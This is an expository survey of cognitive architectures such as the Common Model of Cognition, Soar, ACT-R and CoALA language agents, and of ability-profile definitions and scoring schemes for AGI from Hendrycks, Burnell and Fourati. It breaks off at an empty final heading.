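| Band | Typical duration | Example from arithmetic |
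|---|---|---|
| Biological | up to about 10 milliseconds | A neuron fires. |
| Cognitive | about 0.1 to 10 seconds | A pupil recalls that 4 × 7 = 28 and writes down the 8. |
| Rational | minutes to hours | The pupil finishes a page of problems. |
| Social | days to months | The pupil learns long multiplication at school. |

The architecture is easiest to see in the cognitive band. A pupil with two seconds to solve an arithmetic problem has no time to check the work or try another method, so the limits of memory affect what the pupil writes. Over ten minutes, a careful pupil can check the work and try another method if the first one fails, so anyone who knows arithmetic can predict the final answer without knowing how the pupil's memory works.

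Moving between bands is difficult. Much of cognitive psychology measures effects that last tens of milliseconds, but educational results that matter take tens of hours. In *Spanning seven orders of magnitude* (2002), John Anderson, who created ACT-R, examined whether models of the mind can connect these timescales. He separated the claim that slow learning reduces to faster processes from the claim that studying those processes helps to improve teaching. The first could be true without the second. Learning arithmetic might consist entirely of small memory events, yet a school might still improve its results more by rearranging lessons than by studying those events.

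The durations in the table are for humans. Transistors switch far faster than neurons fire, so a machine could have the same cognitive architecture as a person but run it at a different speed.

### The Common Model of Cognition

Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere, who works on ACT-R, argued in *A Standard Model of the Mind* (2017) that several architectures had come to share a core of assumptions. They named this core after the Standard Model of particle physics, but researchers now usually call it the Common Model of Cognition. It describes "human-like minds", which are natural or artificial minds sufficiently similar to human minds in structure and function. A machine could therefore perform at a human level without fitting the model.

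Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom's "A Standard Model of the Mind" draws mainly on Soar, ACT-R and Sigma. Soar works towards a goal by selecting one operation at a time, and creates a subgoal when it lacks the knowledge to choose. ACT-R is more closely tied to psychology, and modellers routinely compare its timing and errors with those of people in experiments. Rosenbloom's Sigma provides similar functions using graphical models, which are networks that represent how probable different combinations of facts are.

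The Common Model has five components. Working memory holds whatever the mind is using at the moment, and the other components communicate through it. Declarative memory stores facts for the long term, and procedural memory stores know-how as rules that link a condition to an action. Perception and action (or "motor") modules connect the mind to the world. The stored facts and rules carry numbers that reflect, for example, how often a fact has come up or how useful a rule has been. These numbers help determine which fact or rule the mind uses when several fit.

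The whole system runs on a cycle of about 50 milliseconds. On each cycle, procedural memory compares its rules with the contents of working memory and selects one action. The action changes working memory, which may start a search for a fact or a hand movement. Many processes run in parallel within and between the components, but deliberate actions happen one at a time. The model has no separate planning module, so a plan emerges over many cycles.

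The first part of multiplying 27 by 14 on paper, which is working out 27 × 4, might go like this:

1. Perception puts the digits into working memory, which also holds the goal of multiplying 27 by 4 from right to left.
2. A rule that fits this situation requests the product of 4 and 7 from declarative memory.
3. Declarative memory returns 28. This can take several cycles, and similar facts such as 4 × 6 = 24 compete with the right one.
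4. Another rule tells the action module to write 8 and keeps the 2 in working memory.
5. A further request, for 4 × 2, brings back 8.
6. A rule for carrying adds the 2, and the hand writes 10 in front of the 8, which makes 108.

The model also locates the source of a mistake. If the 2 is lost from working memory by step 6, the rule for carrying has nothing to match, and the person's final answer is 358. If declarative memory returns 24 instead of 28 at step 3, the person writes 104 and gets a final answer of 374. A test of capability would mark both people wrong, although both can multiply. An architecture attributes the first error to working memory and the second to the recall of facts.

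Learning happens as a side effect of doing the task. Practice can combine two rules into one, and the person may also store 27 × 14 = 378 as a fact, so that solving the problem again takes a single act of recall. Wang and colleagues objected to Marr's levels on the grounds that people have no fixed method for each kind of problem. The Common Model partly answers this objection because its components and cycle are fixed but the method is not.

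Laird and his co-authors deliberately left much open, including how emotion works and how a mind monitors its own thinking. In USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *2017 Symposium*, the organisers of a conference on the model explain that an omission often means researchers still need to reach a consensus on the topic, not that they agree it is unimportant.

Some critics doubted that there was much of a consensus. In *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, Bello and Bringsjord object to a "glaring omission" and question the standard of evidence for convergence. The second objection has some force because the three architectures are closely related. Laird and Rosenbloom were both students of Newell's and built Soar with him, and ACT-R and Soar both use the kind of condition-action rules that Newell brought into psychology. The architectures may therefore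 agree because they started from the same assumptions.

The wider field looks much less unified. *40 years of cognitive architectures* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2020) estimates that several hundred architectures exist. It reviews 84 of them, of which 49 were still under active development, and their designs drew on fields as far apart as neuroscience and psychoanalysis. After forty years of work, researchers had not settled on even a few designs, though the number of architectures alone does not show that they contradict one another, since many had different purposes.

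Another difficulty is that researchers have no agreed granularity or level of abstraction at which to list the components of a mind. *Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds* (2017) contrasts this with particle physics, which has a recognised list of particles and symmetry laws that help physicists make predictions. The Common Model counts perception as one component, although vision and hearing could be two. Its memory for facts could also be divided into general knowledge, such as what a train is, and memories of particular journeys.

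### Looking for the Common Model in brain scans

If a theory correctly describes how the mind is organised, brain activity might show signs of that organisation. In 2021, Andrea Stocco and colleagues looked for such signs in scans of 200 people from the Human Connectome Project, a large collection of data on healthy young adults. The scans used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Stocco and colleagues used six of the seven kinds of task that the project's volunteers had done in the scanner, ranging from language to judging whether moving shapes seemed to interact. They left out one that served only to locate areas controlling movement.

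To compare the Common Model with a brain, researchers first had to match each component to a brain region. They assigned working memory to the prefrontal cortex, declarative memory to the hippocampus and the temporal lobe around it, procedural memory to the basal ganglia, and perception and action to the sensory and motor areas of the cortex. These assignments are an additional assumption because the model itself is "purely functional", as *Increased Basal Ganglia Modulatory Effective Connectivity Observed in Resting-State fMRI*, a study of people with Parkinson's disease, points out.

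Stocco and colleagues then compared the Common Model with six rivals, which had the same five regions but different connections. Three were hub-and-spoke designs, in which every signal between two outer regions had to pass through a hub. The hub was the region for working, declarative or procedural memory. The other three were hierarchies, in which signals started in perception, passed through the three memories and ended in action. The hierarchies differed only in whether procedural memory came first, second or third among the memories.

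The method was dynamic causal modelling, which Steffen and Sibert describe in *Less Than the Sum of its Parts*. For each candidate network, a computer simulates how activity spreads between brain regions after the person sees something or starts a new part of the task. It converts the simulated activity into the blood-oxygen signal a scanner would detect, then adjusts the connection strengths until the simulated signal matches the recorded one as closely as possible. A network with the right connections should better predict when each region becomes active. The comparison also penalises complexity, because a network with more connections can fit almost any data more closely.

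The Common Model outperformed all six alternatives. However, five regions have 20 possible one-way connections, each of which can be present or absent, so there are 2²⁰ possible networks, or just over a million. A better network could easily exist among those nobody tested.

Hake and colleagues, who included Stocco, therefore analysed the same data again without choosing the candidates in advance. They used Granger causality, a method from economics. To find out whether region *x* influences region *y*, the simplest version compares two equations:

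*y*(*t*) = β₀ + β₁*y*(*t* − 1)

*y*(*t*) = β₀ + β₁*y*(*t* − 1) + β₂*x*(*t* − 1)

The first model predicts the activity of *y* from its own recent past, and the second adds the recent past of *x*. If the second predicts significantly better, *x* "Granger-causes" *y*. The team applied a fuller version of this test to all five regions at once and combined the results across people and tasks.

The resulting network agreed with the Common Model on 22 of 25 possible connections, counting each region's influence on itself. It resembled the Common Model more than it resembled any of the six rivals. It also had two connections that the Common Model lacks, from perception and action to declarative memory. Hake and colleagues suggest that these could help the brain store what a person saw and did as a guide for later. They warn that the connections varied considerably from task to task, and that adding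 more regions could change the result.

Steffen and Sibert later repeated the original comparison for 100 people doing the task with moving shapes, and the Common Model won again. To examine what winning meant, they then checked how well the model predicted activity in each region separately. Their baseline, a flat line at the region's average activity, was off by about 0.791 on their scale.

| Component | Average error of the Common Model | People for whom it beat the flat line |
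|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.65 | 94 of 100 |
| Working memory | 0.737 | 54 of 100 |
| Action | 0.75 | 45 of 100 |
| Declarative memory | 0.779 | 5 of 100 |
| Procedural memory | 0.786 | 9 of 100 |

Only 2 of the 100 people had a significant fit in all five regions, and 4 had none in any region. Procedural memory had the worst fit on average, although in the theory it selects the action on every cycle. Part of the reason may be that the basal ganglia are small, lie deep in the brain and are hard to scan. They may also be equally active in every part of the task, which would leave no change in activity for the method to detect.

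The rival networks fitted the separate regions about as well as the Common Model did. On average, the Common Model fitted a region better than the flat line did in 41.4 people, compared with 39.4 to 42.4 for the rivals. The Common Model also has slightly more connections than its rivals, and Steffen and Sibert are not sure that the usual penalty for complexity works properly when some regions fit badly. They propose comparing it with randomly connected networks of equal complexity, which should do as well if complexity explains the result. They do not think their findings invalidate the earlier comparisons.

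Better choices of brain region might help. Sibert, Hake and Stocco (2022), in *The Structured Mind at Rest*, extended the approach to people lying in the scanner without a task, and selected regions by pooling many earlier imaging studies. They suggest that the same procedure could test finer versions of the model that separate vision from hearing, or general knowledge from memories of events.

Even a perfect fit would leave most of the theory untested. The scanner took one image every 720 milliseconds, long enough for about 14 of the model's cycles, so the data provide almost no evidence on whether a 50-millisecond cycle exists. They also can't show whether the basal ganglia apply rules or choose actions in some other way. Any theory with the same connections between the same regions would make the same predictions here. The scans support a claim about one piece of the architecture, namely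 which parts of the brain influence one another, at a granularity of five parts.

The result also has limited relevance to machines, because evidence that people have this architecture can't show that intelligence requires it.

### Large modules or very small components

The Common Model's components are large, and its designers decided in advance what each one does and how it connects to the rest. Kristinn Thórisson and Eric Nivel argued for a much finer division in *Achieving artificial general intelligence through peewee granularity* (2009). They reasoned that a generally intelligent system must learn new skills by itself and combine them with its old ones. This is hard for a system made of a few big modules, because each module is a complicated program that only its programmers know how to change. They proposed using a very large number of tiny components instead, each simple enough that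 the system can work out the effects of connecting it to others and rearrange the connections while it runs.

A hand-built arithmetic module, for example, might take two numbers and return their product. A finer-grained system might have separate components for splitting a number, adding two numbers and comparing a new problem with an old one. Given 28 × 14 just after solving 27 × 14, it could combine these components to add 14 to the previous answer, a method no programmer had written.

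This fits the view of Wang, Thórisson and colleagues that people put each solution together from small steps as they go. On this view, a large module is the wrong unit because it fixes a sequence of steps that should be able to vary.

The freedom makes control harder. Five components have 20 possible one-way connections, but a thousand have 999,000. The system has to find useful arrangements among them in time to act, and whatever guides that search becomes a fixed part of the architecture too. Thórisson and Nivel accept that managing so many components in real time is part of what an architecture has to do.

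The Common Model also allows for change within its five components. Procedural memory in Soar and ACT-R consists of many small rules, and both systems can form new ones from experience. A Soar program could learn the shortcut for 28 × 14 as a rule, but it could not add a sixth component or change the cycle. Thórisson wants machines to take over much more of their own construction, so he disagrees with the builders of Soar about how much of a mind has to stay fixed.

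### Putting separately built functions together

Most AI researchers have never worked with an architecture of either sort. They study one function at a time, such as vision or planning, and leave open how the functions would work together. Temple University's *AI as a Whole*, a page from Wang's introductory course, distinguishes three strategies for moving from this work to a complete system.

Researchers who follow a hybrid strategy develop each function with whatever theory suits it and combine the results later, at the risk that the theories turn out to be incompatible. In an integrated strategy, they design the architecture first and then build modules to fit it, possibly using a different technique for each. They avoid some of the conflicts but have to decide early which functions a mind needs and how to coordinate them. In a unified strategy, they start with a small core system that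 uses a single technique and extend it step by step, so success depends on how versatile that technique is. According to Wang, mainstream AI mostly follows the hybrid strategy, while the AGI community has explored the other two. His own system, NARS, follows the unified strategy.

Projects can move between these strategies. Soar began close to the unified end, with one kind of long-term memory, and learned only by turning the results of solving subgoals into new rules. Its developers later added separate memories for facts and past events, as well as learning from reward, but they kept Newell's hope for a single theory.

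Wang expects the hybrid strategy to fail because researchers who study a function by itself choose definitions that make it manageable, and these definitions can conflict. In machine learning, for example, people commonly define learning as running an algorithm on data to produce a model for some problem. The definition is exact and simple, and it has been fruitful. But it treats learning as a stage that comes before the model is used, whereas people learn while doing things. Suppose an engineer connects such a learner to a planner, and a step of a plan fails for a reason the system has never encountered. The planner needs the learner to learn from this one failure immediately, but the learner may be designed only for large batches of data collected beforehand. The two programs are easy to connect, but they are based on different ideas of when learning happens.

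Wang calls this incommensurability, the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for theories that share no common standard for judging them. He concludes that the difficulties of integration are mainly theoretical, and he cites the Strategic Computing Program, an American project of the 1980s. In their history of the program, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman wrote that developing components was crucial but that "connecting the components is more crucial".

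Wang's argument shows why combining functions is hard, but not that it is always impossible. Developers now routinely connect language models to calculators and search engines, whose designers made very different assumptions. The language model translates a question into a form the calculator accepts, then puts the result back into a sentence. This works well for a tool that does one job and returns an answer. Wang is more concerned with functions such as learning, reasoning and perception, which continuously influence one another in people. Translating between two finished programs does not connect them in that way.

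Architectures do not fit neatly into Wang's classification of definitions. He cites Newell's 1990 book both among the milder behaviour definitions and as an attempt to organise separate functions into a whole. The Temple University course page lists Soar under function and cognitive modelling under behaviour.

Cognitive architectures fall under both types because their builders want different things from them. Suppose two researchers use the same architecture for arithmetic. One compares behaviour, adjusting the architecture until it forgets to carry a digit about as often as schoolchildren do and takes about as long over each problem. The other is concerned with function, and wants a robot that can work out how many boxes fit in a van, so only cares whether perception, memory and planning work together well enough to get the right answer. Neither type of definition refers to internal states,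 so the shared architecture doesn't affect how Wang's scheme classifies the two projects. People who think a machine should resemble us in its internal organisation would say that the architecture is what matters.

### Language-model agents

Language models, which generate text by predicting how it continues, have brought much of this vocabulary back into use. By itself, a language model keeps no record of past conversations. To turn it into an agent that can work on a long task, developers surround it with a harness, software that supplies the model's inputs, memory and tools and carries out its actions. In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (CoALA, 2023), Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao, Karthik Narasimhan and Thomas Griffiths proposed describing such agents in the terms Newell and his successors used.

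A CoALA agent has a working memory, which holds the information available for the current decision, and up to three kinds of long-term memory. Episodic memory stores past events, semantic memory stores facts, and procedural memory consists of the language model's weights and the agent's code. The agent can act on the outside world, for example by using a website or moving a robot. It can also act internally by reasoning, retrieving information from long-term memory or writing to it. In each decision cycle, the agent proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out. To multiply 27 by 14, it might consider working out the partial products in text or calling a calculator, choose the calculator, and put 378 into working memory for the next cycle.

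Sumers and his co-authors also made a more specific comparison, between language models and the rules in early rule-based systems that rewrote one string of symbols as another. A language model also turns one string into another, but it assigns probabilities to many possible continuations instead of applying an explicit rule. The older architectures placed these rules inside a larger structure of memories and control, and CoALA puts the language model in the same position.

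At a coarse granularity, the two kinds of system are similar. Both repeatedly read a limited working memory, select an action and update the memory with the result. But their cycles differ greatly in size. A person who thinks for one minute goes through about 1,200 cycles of the Common Model, while a language-model agent may produce a minute's worth of written reasoning in a single step of its loop. The harness controls only what happens between steps, and most of the thinking takes place within them.

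The memories match less well. The Common Model stores facts and know-how separately, whereas a language model's weights contain both, and nobody can point to the part that holds 4 × 7 = 28 and the part that holds the method for carrying. The Common Model also assumes that every kind of long-term memory changes as the mind works, but developers usually keep the weights of an agent's language model fixed while it is in use, so the agent learns mostly by saving notes or code that it reads later.

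Even where both have a memory of past events, the mechanisms can differ. ACT-R gives each stored item a base activation that depends on every previous use:

*B* = ln(*t*₁^−0.5 + *t*₂^−0.5 + …)

Here *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on are the times since each use, and 0.5 is the usual decay rate. If someone used the fact 4 × 7 = 28 four seconds ago and 100 seconds ago, its activation is ln(0.5 + 0.1), or about −0.51. Without the earlier use it would be about −0.69, and lower activation makes recall slower and less reliable. Anderson and colleagues based the formula on how people's memories strengthen with practice and fade with time.

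Generative Agents, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023, also favours recent memories. Each character has a long plain-text list of observations, and the software retrieves those with the highest combined scores for recency, importance and relevance to the situation. The recency score depends only on when the character last retrieved the memory, so the number of earlier retrievals doesn't affect it. This rule was good enough for the designers' goal of believable characters, but it does not reproduce the effect of practice that ACT-R's formula was designed to capture.

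Some of the people who built the older architectures now use them to look for gaps in newer systems. In *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents* (2025), Robert Wray, James Kirk and Laird listed patterns of organisation that had appeared independently in several earlier architectures and checked which also appear in agents that use language models. Many of these agents observe, decide and act in a loop, and many break a large goal into smaller ones. A less common pattern is reconsideration, in which a system checks whether a goal it has committed to still makes sense after circumstances change. An agent that keeps its whole history in working memory may happen to notice such a change, but a simple loop of reasoning and acting does not require it to check.

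## Lists of human abilities

Comparing cognitive architectures requires a theory of how a mind is organised. Without such a theory, a researcher can still assess how closely a machine matches people by listing things people can do, such as remembering a story, following an argument or recognising a face. The researcher can test each ability without knowing how the machine works internally, then compare the machine's scores, which make up its cognitive profile, with human scores.

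Two recent papers define AGI in roughly this way. Each divides general intelligence into ten parts, but they draw the divisions differently. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its ten from a theory behind human intelligence tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, draws more broadly on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science.

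### How psychologists get abilities from test scores

Hendrycks and colleagues use Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory starts from the observation that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which psychologists call the positive manifold. Some abilities are more closely related than others. For example, people with large vocabularies often know a lot of history, but they are only slightly more likely than others to match shapes quickly.

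Factor analysis is a statistical method for explaining such patterns with a small number of hidden quantities, or factors. In the simplest case there is one factor, *F*, and a person's score on test *i* is

*x*ᵢ = λᵢ*F* + *e*ᵢ

where λᵢ, the loading, measures how strongly the test depends on the factor, and *e*ᵢ covers everything peculiar to that test. If the scores and the factor are on a standard scale and the peculiar parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Suppose a vocabulary test correlates at 0.56 with a history test and at 0.48 with a reading test, and history and reading correlate at 0.42. Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for history and 0.6 for reading reproduce all three figures.

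Three tests are too few to show whether one factor is enough, because three loadings can fit almost any three positive correlations. Twelve tests have 66 correlations and only 12 loadings, so a single factor can fail to fit, and with a varied set of tests it usually does. For example, puzzles that need no prior knowledge correlate with one another more strongly than a single factor can explain, so the analyst adds a second factor for them. The new factors also correlate with one another, which the analyst can explain by adding a more general factor above them.

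The resulting hierarchy has three layers, or strata (Fourati, 2025, *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*). The top layer is a general factor, *g*. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as reasoning with unfamiliar material, acquired knowledge and processing speed. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction or remembering which items belong together.

Hendrycks and colleagues call Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. One of them, Kevin McGrew, helped develop it, so he is partly judging his own work. But the theory draws on more than a century of factor analysis, and since about 2000 the designers of almost all major clinical intelligence tests have followed it, at least implicitly.

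### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They divide these abilities into ten components worth ten points each, and only a system with all 100 points qualifies as AGI. The components are based on the broad abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of intelligence, and most of the tasks within them are based on the theory's narrow abilities.

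| Component | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematical ability | Solve problems in geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a 14-day trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
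| Working memory | Put four nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the end of a novel shown yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a text as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
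| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The jump from 27 to 57 came mainly from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. In reasoning, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction and planning, half marks for induction, and none for adaptation. Adaptation is worth one point and is measured by the Wisconsin Card Sorting test, in which a person sorts cards and has to work out the rule from being told only "right" or "wrong".

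Both models scored zero for storing new memories. Developers often work around this weakness by giving a model a very long text to read each time, including earlier conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" because strong working memory hides the lack of long-term storage. The workaround takes a lot of computation, and they expect it to fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience. They test the two kinds of memory separately to expose the difference.

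Each of the ten components counts for 10 of the 100 points, but the tasks within them have different weights. Planning counts for one point, while fluency in retrieving ideas, which includes listing uses for a pencil and naming objects quickly, counts for six. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. Their definition consists of task descriptions with examples rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the exact questions, but two graders can give the same system different totals.

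In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year. Their website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and nobody appears to have published a score for a 2026 model. The score of 57 belongs to GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell's co-authors include Shane Legg, who proposed the term "artificial general intelligence" in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. Legg did not know that Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997. Google DeepMind had already published Levels of AGI, which ranks systems by performance and generality. The new framework is an attempt to measure both against people in more detail.

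Burnell and colleagues begin with eight faculties that they regard as building blocks:

- Perception takes in and processes information from the environment.
- Generation produces outputs such as speech, text and movement.
- Attention focuses limited resources on what matters.
- Learning acquires new knowledge and skills.
- Memory keeps information over time.
- Reasoning draws valid conclusions.
- Metacognition monitors and controls the system's own thinking.
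- Executive functions, which include planning and inhibition, keep behaviour directed at a goal.

The list also includes two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which use several of the others together. These partly address Wang's concern about specifying functions in isolation. For example, a system might be able to remember what a friend said and reason well about it, but fail to do both during a conversation.

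Burnell and colleagues designed the framework to cover what a system can do, not how it does it, and cite Marr for this distinction. They therefore avoid dividing memory into short-term and long-term stores, which they regard as mechanisms of the human brain that a machine might not share.

Their protocol has three stages:

1. Evaluators test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should target particular abilities, vary in format and difficulty, and stay private so that no system can train on the answers. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
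2. They give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and access to the same tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults who have at least completed upper secondary school.
3. For each faculty, they calculate the percentage of those people whom the system outperforms. Ten such percentages make up the profile.

If the sample contains 1,000 people and the system beats 720 of them on attention, it is at the 72nd percentile. Burnell and colleagues also want each figure reported with an estimate of its uncertainty, since a generative model can answer the same question very differently from one run to the next.

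A percentile depends on how much people differ. Suppose nearly all adults get between 95 and 99 per cent of some easy task right. A machine that gets 94 per cent right will rank near the bottom, although it can almost always do the task. On a task that most people fail, a mediocre performance could put it in a high percentile.

The paper profiles three hypothetical systems and no real ones. One has serious weaknesses, one scores above the human median on every faculty, and one scores above the best person in the sample on every faculty. Good tests did not yet exist for several faculties. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, the post that launched the framework, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes to create tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. They promised results on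 1 June 2026, but no full profile of a real system seems to have appeared since.

Others have used parts of the framework. *Gubernaut* (2026) presents a software layer that regulates something like emotion in language-model agents, and sorts the layer's effects under the ten faculties. It reports behavioural evidence of improvement only for social cognition. With the layer, agents reacted less strongly to social stress in 15 of 16 cases, but the study had no human baseline, so it could not place the agents on a human scale.

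### Where the two lists draw their boundaries

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | One of the ten components | Outside the faculties, though worth measuring for all of them |
| Movement | Motor skills excluded | Motor control included under generation |
| Understanding other people | Mostly under reasoning, knowledge and vision | A composite faculty of its own |
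| Memory | Three components | One faculty, with learning as another |
| Factual knowledge | A component of its own | Part of memory |
| Mathematics | A component of its own | No faculty of its own |
| Metacognition | No component of its own | A faculty of its own |

CHC includes speed because some people think faster than others and tests can measure the difference. Burnell and colleagues agree that speed is partly cognitive, since a good strategy saves time. But an AI system's speed also depends on its hardware and network connection. If a company moves a model to faster chips, its speed score on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale could rise although its thinking is otherwise the same. Leaving speed out would ignore that some abilities are useful only if they are fast enough, since recognising a hazard ten seconds late doesn't help a driver. Without speed, GPT-5 would have 54 points out of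 90 on that scale, or 60 per cent.

How a list divides up social understanding can change what counts as success. Hendrycks and colleagues give two points for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know or believe. One of their questions describes a shopper who picks up a closed can of crisps that have gone mouldy, and asks whether she is likely to know. GPT-5 received both points. Hendrycks and colleagues place empathy under commonsense knowledge and reading facial expressions under vision. Burnell and colleagues treat social cognition as a single faculty that includes responding appropriately. A system could answer the question about the shopper correctly and still be tactless when telling her about the mould.

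#### Can the mind be tested without the body?

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that cognitive and physical intelligence can be separated. A child learns what "heavy", "behind" and "about to fall" mean largely by moving around and handling things, so some thinking that seems purely mental may depend on physical experience.

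The exclusion is hard to apply consistently. Hendrycks and colleagues ask which path a zip should follow to close a suitcase, which tests knowledge of handling objects but doesn't require hands. Their speed component includes moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately, which for a person is a motor skill. Burnell and colleagues include control of a body or robot, but they separate carrying out a movement from deciding which movement to make. They leave touch and smell for later versions and note that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

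*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated the abilities of several AI systems on eight dimensions that match neither list of ten. Two Gemini 3 models had the highest overall estimates. Across the systems, memory for facts, language and social cognition were among the strongest abilities, while planning and simulating actions and object permanence (understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight) were among the weakest. This pattern could arise because systems trained mostly on text miss something that people learn through their bodies, but a shortage of suitable training data would explain it equally well.

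People who become paralysed as adults can still reason, so intelligence does not constantly need working muscles. But they had a working body while they were learning, so their case cannot show whether a mind could reach the same understanding without ever having one. Mitchell's doubt is therefore a bigger problem for anyone who treats the missing physical abilities as optional than for someone who only wants to test abstract reasoning.

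#### Would a person pass?

Both standards are also hard for individual people to meet. Burnell and colleagues argue that a system that lags behind humans on any of the ten faculties cannot match the generality of human intelligence. If lagging means falling below the median, most people lag on at least one faculty. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. Such people are more common than that because cognitive abilities tend to correlate (the positive manifold), but they would still be a minority.

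Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100 points represents mastery of all the tested areas, which a college degree does not guarantee. Someone born deaf could lose most of the ten points for auditory processing and two more for auditory working memory, but nobody would conclude from this that they lack general intelligence. Wang requires a definition of intelligence to apply to ordinary human beings. These lists meet that requirement only if they describe what people can do collectively, or set a target that is sufficient but not necessary for AGI.

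### One number or ten

Hendrycks and colleagues get 57 by adding GPT-5's scores on the ten components. In the order of the table above, these are 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3, each out of 10. The total equals the arithmetic mean of the scores as percentages. This mean is compensatory, so a strength in one component can make up for a weakness in another, as when full marks in mathematics offset the zero for memory storage.

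Taking the minimum or the geometric mean of the same ten scores gives GPT-5 a result of 0. The minimum is the lowest single score, which is 0. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the scores, which is 0 because one score is 0. GPT-5 is therefore either 57 per cent or 0 per cent of the way to AGI, depending on whether one component can make up for another.

Fourati proposed a compromise in reply to the definition. He argues that general intelligence requires adequate performance in every essential area, and that a good average can hide a failure in one of them. His measure uses the generalised mean,

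*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/*p*)

where the *s* values are the ten scores and *p* controls how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. Setting *p* = 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and *p* = −1 gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down sharply. At *p* = 0 the formula does not work directly, but its limit is the geometric mean. For a system with just two abilities, scoring 90 and 10, the result is 50 at *p* = 1, 40 at *p* = ½, 30 at *p* = 0 and 18 at *p* = −1. Fourati calculates the mean for every value of *p* between −1 and 1, and the average of those results is his coherence score.

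| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| *p* = ½ | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Coherence score | 7 | 24 |

Fourati gives GPT-5's average as 58, where Hendrycks and colleagues have 57. Fourati's geometric mean of 16 is a more important discrepancy, because it should be zero. Fourati replaces each zero score with one millionth to keep the mean above zero. Applied to the published row, with full marks counting as 1, this floor gives a geometric mean of about 15 per cent. A floor of one thousandth would give 31 per cent and a floor of one trillionth 4 per cent, though the differences between these floors are too small to measure with a memory test. The floor has less influence on the coherence score of 24, but that score depends on the range of *p*, which Fourati also chose.

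He supports his measure by pointing out that 24 is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18 and 10 per cent. For GPT-4, he compares the coherence score of 7 with a score of about 6 on a different benchmark. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability have different units. There is no reason to expect them to agree, and they would stop matching if the puzzles were made harder or easier.

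His measure better shows which improvements would matter. He simulates a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 per cent for memory storage and is otherwise the same. On the published figures, the arithmetic mean would rise only from 57 to 60, while the geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54. If memory is a bottleneck for everything else, as Hendrycks and colleagues also believe, the larger rise better reflects the improvement.

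Even so, any such score depends on the granularity of the list, and stricter averages depend on it more. Suppose someone merged the three memory components, for which GPT-5 has 4, 0 and 4 points, into a single one with 27 per cent. The list would then have eight components of equal weight. With no change to the model, GPT-5's arithmetic mean would rise from 57 to 65, and its geometric mean from 0 to 58. Splitting a component has the opposite effect. GPT-5 gets 70 per cent for on-the-spot reasoning, but Fourati calculates that the weighted geometric mean of the five abilities inside that component is 19 per cent, because one of them is zero.

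Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They compare the mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, and warn that a system with a total score of 90 but no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. The choice of average affects claims about how far away AGI is, which is what most people have used the total for. It doesn't affect whether a machine qualifies as AGI under their definition, because any average of ten perfect scores is 100.

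Burnell and colleagues avoid an overall score but still need one for each faculty. They say the simplest approach is to combine the results of all the tasks within a faculty, though a statistical model that accounts for each question's difficulty could be more reliable. Their memory faculty covers facts, personal events, skills and intentions. A system that stored an enormous number of facts but remembered nothing from yesterday might get an average memory score, so the problem Fourati identified in the total score could also occur within a single faculty.

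### Do human factors carry over to machines?

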